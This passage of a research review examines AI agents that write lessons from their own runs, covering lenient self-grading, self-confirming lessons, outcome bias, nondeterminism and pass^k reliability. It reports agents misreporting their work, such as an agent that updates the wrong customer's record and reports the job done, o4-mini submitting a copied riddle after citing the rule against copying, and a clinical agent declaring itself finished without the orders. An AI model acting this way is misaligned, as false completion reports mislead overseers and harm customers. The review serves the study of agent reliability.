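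q = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

They estimated these quantities on 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark that requires the agent to query databases, and got e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. With a clean memory, 28% of the first approved records would be wrong. A memory made up of those records would raise the agent's error rate to 43%, and 39% of the next batch would be wrong. The share of wrong records would eventually level off at 45%. The measured share was 42%, so wrong records accumulated but remained a minority.

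This close match is weak evidence of a feedback loop. An agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. With that error rate and the same grader, the formula gives a share of about 43% without any feedback. Lenient grading alone could therefore explain the result.

An experiment on the same benchmark gives better evidence that inflated grades do harm. A simple program outside the agent lowered the grades of stored queries that crashed, gave inconsistent or empty results, or used a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong. Accuracy averaged 52.4% with no memory, slightly more (54.0%) with memory the agent graded itself, and 56.9% with the corrected grades.

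A stronger judge helped less than outside evidence did. On the factual questions, the correlation between Claude Haiku 4.5's stored grades and the truth was 0.22. Using GPT-5.4's judgements to correct the grades raised the correlation to 0.32, while using a checker that looked up evidence raised it to 0.81. Even when three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes all agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

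### Separate writers and reviewers

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Self-Confirmation Trap" for a stored lesson that endorses a mistake the agent made during the run. For example, an airline forbids customers to pay for booking changes with a travel certificate. An agent tries this anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order, so its lesson recommends a new order but keeps the forbidden payment.

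Their remedy, Execute–Distill–Verify, gives these jobs to different models. Two models each attempt the task twice without seeing each other's work. A third compares the four runs and writes one to three lessons. The first two then review each lesson separately, with access to all four runs, the rules and the tools' responses. A lesson enters the memory only if both approve it.

Three people judged lessons from customer-service tasks for an online shop without knowing which method had produced them. They classified 22% of the lessons as traps when an agent reflected on its own run, compared with 16% for ReasoningBank, 11% for a version of ReasoningBank that compares four runs, and 5% for Execute–Distill–Verify. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons these percentages cover.

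They also tested whether such lessons do harm. They picked new tasks for which the agent retrieved a confirmed trap, then ran them with the lesson in place, removed or corrected. Each version had 60 runs:

| Lesson | Runs that repeated the mistake | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

This is more direct evidence of harm than the rerun in *Honest Lying*, because only that lesson changed. The agent still made the mistake in 30% of runs without the lesson, so the lesson accounts for only part of the problem. If the runs were independent, the 20-point drop after removal would have a margin of error of about 17 points, and the 15-point rise in success could be due to chance. The runs may not be independent, since several could come from the same task.

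The two reviewers together rejected 88% of the wrong lessons, along with 18% of the correct ones. This raised the share of correct lessons from 80% of those proposed to 96.5% of those both reviewers approved. Alone, one reviewer would have approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other 32%. If their misses were independent, both would have approved 12.8% of the wrong lessons, very close to the actual 12%.

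So these two reviewers didn't seem to share many blind spots, unlike the GPT-5.4 judges. One likely reason is that the reviewers used different models and could consult the rules and the tools' responses, while the GPT-5.4 judges had to rely on built-in knowledge.

The review step produced only a small part of the final gain. On the online-shop tasks, the agent succeeded 82.2% of the time with no memory, 82.9% with lessons from its own reflection and 88.6% with the full method. Without the review step, the method reached 87.1%. Building the memory took 85% more tokens than ordinary reflection.

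The advantage also held on new tasks in three areas of customer service. The agent averaged 76.4% with no memory, 76.5% with its own lessons and 85.1% with the full method.

However, the reviewers only reread existing runs and never tested a lesson. They had also carried out the task, so they could bring the same misunderstanding to the review. If both models wrote the refund date in the wrong format on all four attempts, the reviewers would see four real errors and no successful call to compare them with.

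### Should each lesson cite its evidence?

Du discusses a proposal that agents cite specific events for every lesson. For example, an agent that calls a tool unreliable might have to point to three failures. A program could then check that those failures happened, and a person could review them. Requiring citations would probably catch a lesson about a tomato when the task involved only a mug.

Requiring citations might not catch the refund agent's lesson, because the agent could cite three real errors that show the lookup failed but not why. Citations would still make the mistake easier to find, since a reviewer who saw the three calls side by side might notice that they all used the same date format. But Du acknowledges that the cited events may be unrepresentative. In *Honest Lying*, the first remedy made the model quote a failed step, and the model solved no more tasks than it did when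 its memory was erased.

A developer can make the requirement stricter. The agent's software could search the whole log for successful calls, so that the agent doesn't cite only failures. It could also group errors from identical calls and count each group once. It could exclude runs in which the agent was already following the lesson, because the lesson may have affected the outcome, but this requires a record of which lessons the agent read before each run. Wang and colleagues keep such a record in their analysis, even for lessons they have since deleted.

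### Expiry and retesting

Du also recommends that lessons expire periodically. If the refund agent's lesson expired after a month, the agent would call the lookup again and might use the right date format. If it made the same mistake, it would probably write the same lesson again. Expiry also removes true lessons, which the agent may then have to relearn through new failures.

Xiong and colleagues tested two more selective ways of deleting records. The first removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period. When the memory contained only runs that agreed with known answers, this method shrank the memory by 60% to 83% and lowered success by at most 1.5 points. But it would keep a false lesson that the agent retrieved on every run.

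The second method removed records if the agent had often done badly after retrieving them. This raised success by 0.9 to 4.3 points when the agent's results were judged against known answers. When a language model judged them instead, success rose by 0.7 points for the medical agent but fell by 3.0 points for the driving agent and 7.6 for the network agent. Even with accurate judgments, this method could miss the refund agent's mistake, because the agent would usually do well after retrieving the false lesson as long as searching the emails usually worked.

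The most direct check is to call the lookup again, preferably with an order and a date format that the developer knows are valid, because an agent that designed its own test might repeat its original mistake. One successful call would disprove "The order lookup always fails", but testing "The order lookup often fails" would take many calls. Some lessons are too dangerous to test on a live system. For instance, the agent would need a copy of the system to find out whether deleting a certain folder breaks a program.

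Until someone runs the test, the agent can store what it observed instead of its diagnosis. The note "The lookup returned an error for the date 04/03/2026" is true whatever caused the error, and it leaves the agent free to try another format.

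## Can a chance outcome become a lasting rule?

The refund agent could have found the cause of its errors, but some failures happen by chance. Suppose an agent sends a parcel with a courier that delivers 95% of parcels on time, and this one arrives late. If the agent stores the lesson "Use the other courier", and the other courier delivers only 80% on time, the agent will make worse decisions later, even though its observations were accurate.

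Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

### Outcome bias in people

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had faced the same odds in both versions.

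Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version of the case. The gap between successes and failures was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. It was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

Outcomes can be evidence, however. In Baron and Hershey's example, each card you draw from a deck gives you information about the deck if you don't know how many of its cards are red, but not if you know it is an ordinary deck and you put each card back. Similarly, a late parcel is useful evidence about a courier you have never used, but it adds very little to what you know about one with thousands of recorded deliveries.

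### Different instructions after success and failure

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a system for storing lessons across different tasks, shows how outcome bias could enter an agent's memory. A language model first judges whether a run succeeded. The agent's model is then instructed to extract the strategies that worked after a success, or to work out why the run failed and how to prevent that in future after a failure. It writes up to three lessons per run, and the software later retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks.

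On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, this raised the success rates of three models by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points. Lessons from failures seemed to help. On the 187 shopping tasks, the success rate was 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when lessons from failures were added, a difference of only six tasks.

The gains may not hold for stronger agents. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ReasoningBank with GPT-5 mini. Without lessons, GPT-5 mini did about as well on WebArena as the best agent in the original comparison had done with them. ReasoningBank raised its success rate by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance, but lowered it by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled the task order.

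Ouyang and colleagues' judge labelled 72.7% of runs correctly, and in their simulations the agent did about equally well with judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time. But a more accurate judge wouldn't solve the problem of luck. It would correctly label the late parcel a failure, and the model would then have to explain what went wrong with a good decision.

### An experiment with luck

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether lessons written after chance outcomes change later decisions. The experiment used 256 artificial tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that cost the same and differed only in reliability. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recent runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

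For each task, Nakayashiki wrote logs of a previous run in which an agent had called either the better or the worse tool, and assigned each run a success or a temporary error. A model read one of these logs and wrote a lesson, using ReasoningBank's published instructions with small changes. Then a new session of the same model had to name the tool it would call first on the next run. It saw the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one note from memory, which was either a lesson or an irrelevant fact about the task.

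The record made the right choice fairly clear. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the worse tool's 60.4%. Nakayashiki designed every task so that one more outcome couldn't reverse the ranking.

The tests ran in October 2026 on eleven current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nakayashiki had already published the plan, prompts and analysis code with a timestamp, so the main measures could not have been chosen to fit the results.

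The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after a run with the better one:

| Note in memory | Previous run succeeded | Previous run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written after the success | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Lesson written after the failure | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| Irrelevant note | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The main measure is a difference-in-differences, which separates the effect of the lesson from the effect of simply hearing about the failure. With an irrelevant note, the worse-tool rate was 0.3 points higher after a failure than after a success. With the lesson that the model had written about that run, it was 11.5 points higher. The difference between these two figures is the effect of the lessons:

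(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

Nakayashiki reports this as +0.112, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.097 to 0.126.

The lesson written after a failure had almost no effect if the model then read that the previous run had succeeded. It misled models only when they also read about the failure that had prompted it, so the experiment doesn't show that such a lesson becomes a lasting rule. The experiment also didn't test whether the lesson would mislead a model again after a later failure. If the lesson would, the harm could recur often, because a tool that works 84% of the time has about an 82% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

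In the sample task, switching to the worse tool would lower the chance of success from 84% to 60%. If the model switched in an extra 11.2% of runs after a failure, its success rate across all runs after a failure would fall by about 2.7 percentage points.

### Good advice in the wrong place

Some of the lessons that led models to make worse choices were sensible. In one task, a backup tool that had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs failed by chance. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the other tool in the same run, which is good advice right after a failure. On the next run, nothing had failed yet, but Qwen cited this advice and first called the other tool, which had succeeded in only 196 of 365 runs. When given the irrelevant note instead, it chose the better tool and explained that the earlier failure didn't affect the new run.

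Other lessons were themselves wrong. Grok 4.7 wrote that a tool's historical success rate was "a weak tie-break", then chose the worse tool on the next run. After a similar failure, Claude Opus 5.5 instead noted that a tool with that record should fail about once in eight runs, and advised continuing to use it.

Nakayashiki chose these examples by fixed rules but didn't measure how common each kind of lesson was. A developer couldn't find the harmful lessons by searching for the worse tool's name. Claude Opus 5.5 named that tool in 67% of its lessons about chance failures and never chose it afterwards, while Grok 4.7 never named it but chose it 10.5% of the time.

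The experiment also can't show whether the advice was necessary. The lesson reminded the model of the failure a second time, and no version of the memory included that second reminder without the advice. A plain note such as "The backup tool returned an error on the last run" would be a useful comparison, especially since storing observations instead of diagnoses is one way to keep false lessons from lasting.

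### How much did the models differ?

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions used for the main measure, so their estimated effect was zero. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed small effects, +0.031 and +0.047, which passed only the less strict of the study's two statistical tests. The other six models showed clear effects, ranging from +0.105 for Grok 4.7 to +0.352 for Qwen 3.8 Max, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at +0.277.

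A zero estimate doesn't prove that these models are immune. The usual confidence interval depends on how much the results vary between tasks. If every task gives zero, the interval has no width, which would imply certainty about untested tasks.

Nakayashiki therefore used a different rule for such cases. It works like the 3/n rule but allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one. If a lesson affected the model's choices on 1.43% of tasks of this kind, the chance of seeing no effect in 256 randomly chosen tasks would be 2.5% (0.9857²⁵⁶). A larger share would be hard to reconcile with the results.

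The difference-in-differences for a single task can range from −2 to 2. It would be 2 if the lesson made the model switch to the worse tool only after a failure and the irrelevant note made it switch only after a success. The average effect could therefore be as large as 2 × 0.0143 in either direction, which gives the reported interval of ±0.029.

This bound is conservative because models given the irrelevant note hardly ever chose the worse tool. It applies only to tasks like those in the experiment.

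In a separate condition, the note told the model to use the worse tool on every run, without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never obeyed this note in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the worse tool only four times. Yet both models were misled by their own lessons after chance failures, so a developer who tested them only with planted instructions would have missed the problem.

### When is switching reasonable?

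In half of the tasks, the record included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect of the lessons was +0.042 in these tasks and +0.181 in the others, which therefore accounted for about four fifths of the overall effect.

This is the difference between the known and unknown decks of cards. If failures are independent, the last one doesn't help predict whether the next run will work, and choosing the worse tool is a clear mistake. If they aren't, the last failure could mean the tool is still broken. Suppose a fault from the last run has probability c of making the next one fail too. In the sample task, the better tool's chance of success would be 0.84(1 − c), and switching to the tool with a 60% chance would be right if c were above about 28%.

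So we shouldn't count the full 11.2 points as clear mistakes. But the possibility of a lasting fault doesn't explain the lesson's effect, because models given the irrelevant note had the same information about the failure and rarely switched. The lesson added no new observation, though a model might have treated it as the product of wider experience, since the prompt said only that the notes came from earlier runs.

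The statement about independence may also explain only part of the difference between the two groups. Nakayashiki compared tasks that included the statement with different tasks that didn't, and did not test the same tasks both ways.

### Lucky successes

If agents judge decisions by their outcomes, a lucky success with the worse tool should encourage them to use it again. Nakayashiki found almost no sign of this. After such a success, the models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The difference-in-differences was +0.002, with an interval from −0.001 to +0.005. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to showing an effect, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

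One possible reason is that the full record still showed that the worse tool was worse. Another is that ReasoningBank's instruction after a failure is worded as if the run contained something to fix. A third is that the agent in the log cited reliability when it chose the better tool, but gave no reason that a lesson could repeat when it chose the worse one. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

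An agent without a reliable record may be easier to mislead. In the WebArena experiment by Ye and colleagues, the agent had to find distances on a map website that sometimes failed to load. It fell back on the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and so ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, and the agent stored the method as a lesson. The earlier it stored the lesson, the more often it retrieved and used the method in later tasks.

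This comes much closer to a chance outcome becoming a lasting rule. The agent had its own lessons to go by, but no table showing how often the formula had given a wrong answer. However, Ye and colleagues noticed this case while reading the agent's memory, and they didn't measure how many tasks the agent failed because of it.

### What could stop it?

Nakayashiki tested two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added an instruction to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second replaced ReasoningBank's two instructions with a neutral one for both outcomes, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change.

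The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The average includes three models that never did so, which the table omits.

| Model | ReasoningBank's instructions | With note on decision quality | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
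| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The neutral instruction had the lower average, but the note worked better for Grok 4.7, and neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The study didn't test the two remedies directly against each other. It also can't show which part of the neutral instruction helped, because it combined two changes: using one instruction for both outcomes and offering a no-change option.

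Both remedies could also make an agent too slow to learn. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so "nothing needs to change" was a good lesson whenever the better tool failed. If the export tool had failed because the company shut it down, the same lesson would have been harmful.

All these figures call for caution. Nakayashiki is the study's only author and used language models for most of the work, including designing the study and drafting the paper. No outside human reviewer had assessed it, and no replication seems to have appeared yet. The data are public, though, and software scored the choices by a fixed rule. The more serious limit is that each model read a single lesson once and named a tool without running it. A real agent might correct itself after trying the worse tool, or it might accumulate many lessons of the same kind.

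A developer can also test a lesson before storing it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating each lesson as a hypothesis, with a stated condition for when it applies. The agent tries the lesson on tasks where it should help, on similar-looking tasks where it might not apply, and on tasks the agent could already do. The software stores the lesson only if it improves results enough on the first group and does little harm on the other two. If a lesson helps but is too broad, the agent gets one chance to narrow its condition.

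This suits lessons like the one about the backup tool, which was useful after an error but not at the start of a run. Tang and colleagues found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and that narrowing some harmful lessons could preserve their benefits. They didn't test lessons from chance outcomes separately, and a test result can also be due to chance. If an agent tried each tool in the sales-export task once, there would be about a 10% chance that the better one would fail and the worse one succeed (0.16 × 0.60). The agent would need to repeat the test many times to be confident that it wasn't replacing one chance result with another.

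## Why does the same agent decide differently on repeated runs?

A new lesson can change an agent's next decision, but two runs can also differ when the task, model and memory are identical, usually because of random sampling. If the model gives "refund" a probability of 70% and "replace" 30% when choosing an action, it will send a refund on about 70% of runs and a replacement on the rest.

Repeated runs usually diverge long before the agent reaches a different decision. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that the first different token always came within the first 1% of the run. With Qwen3-32B, its median position was the ninth token. The first difference may be trivial, such as "First" instead of "Let's", but it changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, so the runs can end up with different plans.

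*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) had agents built on a Qwen and a Llama model repeat 50 clinical tasks at two temperatures. At the higher temperature, 0.7, the agents' actions, orders and final answers all varied more between runs. Part of the increase in order variation for Llama arose because it placed orders on 43 tasks instead of 21, so there were more tasks on which its orders could differ. But of the 20 tasks where it placed orders at both temperatures, 10 went from consistent to inconsistent orders at the higher temperature and none changed the other way.

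### Why doesn't a temperature of zero stop the variation?

The same prompt often produces different text on repeated runs, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. For Qwen3-32B, a temperature of zero only delayed the split between runs, from a median of the 9th token to the 32nd.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the differences between repeated runs to rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

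The text a user receives can depend on how busy the server is. Servers handle requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the additions in the model's calculations, which can change the results. If a server processes exactly the same set of requests twice, it gets exactly the same results. Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that a common explanation, that a chip adds its cores' results in the unpredictable order in which they finish, doesn't apply to ordinary text generation.

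To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when the top two are almost equally probable. An agent can face such a close choice between two tools, and a long run gives rounding errors many chances to change a token.

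Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The change made generation slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26.

### Changes in wording

Even if a model's calculations are exactly repeatable, its decision can change when the prompt is reworded. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models five paraphrases of each task, similar to a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Accuracy depended much more on the wording for some models than for others. Most models coped better with deliberately broken tools than with paraphrases.

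One score for consistency under rewording divides an agent's accuracy on paraphrased tasks by its accuracy on the originals. This can miss some variation, because an agent that fails ten of the original tasks and then ten different ones after the rewording has the same accuracy both times.

An agent that reflects twice on the same failure will rarely write the same lesson word for word, so the runs that follow each reflection will usually start from different prompts, even if the user's wording stays the same.

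### How memory makes small differences last

Two copies of the refund agent start their first task with empty memories. One happens to write the date in the right format and stores the lesson that the order lookup works. The other uses the wrong format and stores the lesson that the lookup always fails. Because of this difference of a few characters, they start the second task with opposite advice.

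A lesson stored early in a run can make an agent's overall score vary much more between runs. Suppose an agent without memory has a 60% chance of success on each of 400 tasks. The standard deviation of its overall score is √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or about 2.4 percentage points. If an early lesson instead fixes the success rate at either 70% or 50%, with equal chances, the average is still 60%, but the standard deviation rises to about 10 points. Adding more tasks would shrink the first figure towards zero, because luck on individual tasks averages out, but the second would stay near 10 points because the lesson affects every later task.

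Ye and colleagues looked for this effect by repeating whole series of web-browsing tasks three times with GPT-5 mini. They compared an agent without memory to one using ReasoningBank and one using Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step procedures from successful runs. In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs with memory than without. If memory made no difference, we would expect about 12. On map tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 2.8 points without memory and 8.3 with ReasoningBank.

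Three runs are too few to measure variation well, but ReasoningBank still increased variation in five of six groups of tasks when Ye and colleagues used six runs. The effect was weaker with other models, where variation increased in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so memory doesn't always amplify chance differences.

### Does the order of tasks matter?

The order of tasks also affects what an agent has in memory when it reaches a particular one. Ye and colleagues compared the benchmarks' default order with two random orders:

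| Benchmark and memory | Default order | First random order | Second random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

Without memory, the agent succeeded on 54.8% of WebArena tasks and 54.9% of VisualWebArena tasks. When the tasks came in random order, both kinds of memory lowered the agent's success rate on WebArena. ReasoningBank did not lower it on VisualWebArena, where tasks also involve images.

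WebArena's default order tends to put easier tasks first, so an agent may start with sound lessons from successful runs. In a random order, it must draw some of its first lessons from hard tasks it failed. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Ye and colleagues tried to improve the lessons by showing the model the grading criteria and error messages, and by telling it to avoid strategies the agent couldn't use. That raised ReasoningBank's score in the first random order from 49.8% to 52.7%, which was still lower than the score without memory.

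### Contradictory lessons

Chance can also leave an agent with lessons that contradict each other. In one WebArena task, the user asked how much they had spent at a shop on a certain day. The agent found no orders and correctly answered $0.00, but the grading software looked for "0" and marked the answer wrong. The agent then stored a lesson to check the user's other accounts for missing purchases.

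If the agent had written "0" on another run, it would have passed, and it might have stored the opposite lesson, that the order history is complete. An agent with both lessons in memory could follow either one, depending on which the software retrieves for the next task. Agent Workflow Memory checks new procedures for duplicates, but that check won't find lessons that contradict each other.

### Actions that don't match the agent's words

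An agent can also contradict itself within a single run. For example, o4-mini cited the rule against copying and then submitted a copied riddle. Comparing repeated runs may not reveal this kind of contradiction, because the agent could make the same mistake every time.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Software checked the records in the company's database instead of relying on what the agent told the customer. In about 10% of failed runs on average, and 28% for o3-pro, the agent made a change that left the records wrong. It might update the wrong customer's record, for instance, and then report that the job was done. Li and colleagues don't say how many of these runs ended with a false report.

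*Same Patient, Different Order* reports 26 tasks on which the Llama agent placed an order on some runs but not on others. In 61 of the 72 runs without an order, the agent declared itself finished. If an agent treats such a statement as evidence of success, it may store a lesson recommending whatever it did.

### How often does an agent succeed every time?

A company that handles thousands of refunds needs an agent that gets the same kind of request right every time. To measure this consistency, *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If every run has a 90% chance of success, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

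Testers can estimate pass^k from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded, as

C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 62%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. Suppose both succeed 80% of the time. If one always fails on the same fifth of its tasks, its pass^8 is 80%. If the other is equally likely to fail on any task, its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

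A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming tasks where tests can pick out a working program, but not refunds, because a customer who gets the wrong refund isn't helped if another run would have got it right.

### Results for current agents

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the rate of succeeding on all eight runs of the same task, was only about 25%, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). Later versions of the benchmark also let the simulated customer use tools, and added banking tasks and voice. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original benchmark's 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

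Li and colleagues ran each of their business tasks 20 times:

| Model | Average success on one run | Tasks with 20 successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi K3 was 9 points behind Claude Opus 5 on single runs, but 30 points behind on the share of tasks it got right every time. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks, and on about 78% of them it succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

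Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, especially on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. These findings come from two benchmarks with one agent design each, so they may not hold for other agents.

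Agents are also limited to shorter tasks when they must succeed more reliably. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures task length by the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time at a task length of at least 16 hours, and 80% of the time at a length of about 3 hours. These rates are averages over different tasks, so they don't show how often the model would succeed if it repeated the same one.

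### Consistent but wrong

An agent can also be perfectly consistent because it always fails. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, an agent built on GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each task three times. In one category it failed all three attempts at all 18 tasks, which would give it a perfect score for outcome consistency on those tasks.

The same problem affects measures that compare repeated success with average success. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the success rate on a single run. An agent that always solves the same tenth of its tasks and never solves the rest has a ratio of 1.

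A false lesson can also make an agent more consistent. For example, the refund agent's lesson could make it search the emails on every run, so a developer who judged the agent only by its consistency would keep the lesson.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If a question has one right answer and two runs give different answers, at least one is wrong, but two runs that agree may both be wrong.

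### When is variation useful?

Variation can improve accuracy if the developer can combine the answers. In a majority vote, the model answers the same question several times without seeing its other answers, and software takes the most common one. If a question has two options and each answer has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 68% of the time with 5 answers and 85% with 25. If each answer has only a 40% chance, those figures fall to 32% and 15%.

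Voting therefore makes a model more consistent, but it improves accuracy only on questions the model usually gets right. For some numerical answers, averaging works better. The insurer's agent that answered either $800 or $1,200, for example, would still be $200 off after a vote.

Variation can be even more useful with a reliable check, because only one attempt has to be right. With 20 attempts and a perfect check, Qwen3.8-27B could have completed 89% of the business tasks instead of 52%. But Li and colleagues' checks relied on knowing the correct final state of the records, which a company usually doesn't know in advance.

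The model can propose an action five times, and the software can then carry out only the most common proposal. Carrying out the action on every run could send a customer five refunds. If all five proposals draw on the same false lesson, they will probably share its mistake. A developer could withhold the lessons from the model for some of the proposals. If the model then consistently proposes a different action, the lessons are probably affecting the decision, and someone can check whether they are true.

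## What evidence would justify trusting an agent that relies on its own reflections?

The evidence a company needs depends on what it is trusting the agent to do. "This payment is correct", "fewer than one payment in 10,000 is wrong" and "the agent's lessons make it more accurate" are separate claims, and good evidence for one may do little to support the others.

Suppose an agent handles the 50,000 invoices a company receives each year. It compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, then either pays it or asks a clerk. An invoice from a paper supplier lists a bank account that doesn't match the company's files. A clerk phones the supplier, who confirms that it has changed banks, and the agent pays. It then stores the lesson "When bank details differ from our files, the files are out of date, so use the details on the invoice." That was true of the paper supplier, but the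 lesson would also lead the agent to pay a criminal who copied a real invoice and changed the account number, which is a common kind of fraud.

### Checking a single payment

For a single payment, the best evidence is a check that doesn't depend on the model. A short program can compare the amount with the order, the quantity with the delivery record and the account number with a list of approved accounts. As with proof-checked mathematics, the assurance comes from the checker, so it holds whatever lesson the agent has drawn.

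The company still has to ask whether the program checks the right things. An invoice can pass all three comparisons even though the goods arrived damaged or an employee invented the order. To look for such gaps, the company can run the program on past payments that turned out to be wrong. If it stops 45 of 60, the other 15 show what the specification leaves out. This test can't include frauds that nobody discovered.

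### How many runs are enough?

By the 3/n rule, 300 independent runs without a failure limit the failure rate to about 1% with 95% confidence, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. For this company, those limits correspond to an average of up to 500 and 5 wrong payments a year. A test can also allow for a few failures, but then it has to be longer:

| Failures in the test | Runs needed for a 1% limit | Runs needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
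|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |

Testers have to choose the number of runs in advance. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If a developer tries 20 versions of the prompt, restarting the count each time, and every version still fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. A plan published before the test, like the one for the study of lessons from luck, lets outsiders see how many versions the developer tried and what counted as a failure.

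An agent with a low overall failure rate can also fail often on rare cases. If one invoice in 5,000 is fraudulent, a test on 30,000 invoices will include about six frauds. An agent that stops all six could still miss up to 39% of frauds, by the same 95% standard. The company therefore needs a separate test with several hundred planted frauds, though these may be easier to spot than frauds by a criminal who has studied the agent.

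### Setting a threshold on past cases

Counting failed runs measures how often a system fails, whereas conformal prediction starts from the error rate the user will accept and makes the system more cautious until it meets that rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applied conformal prediction to text written by GPT-4.

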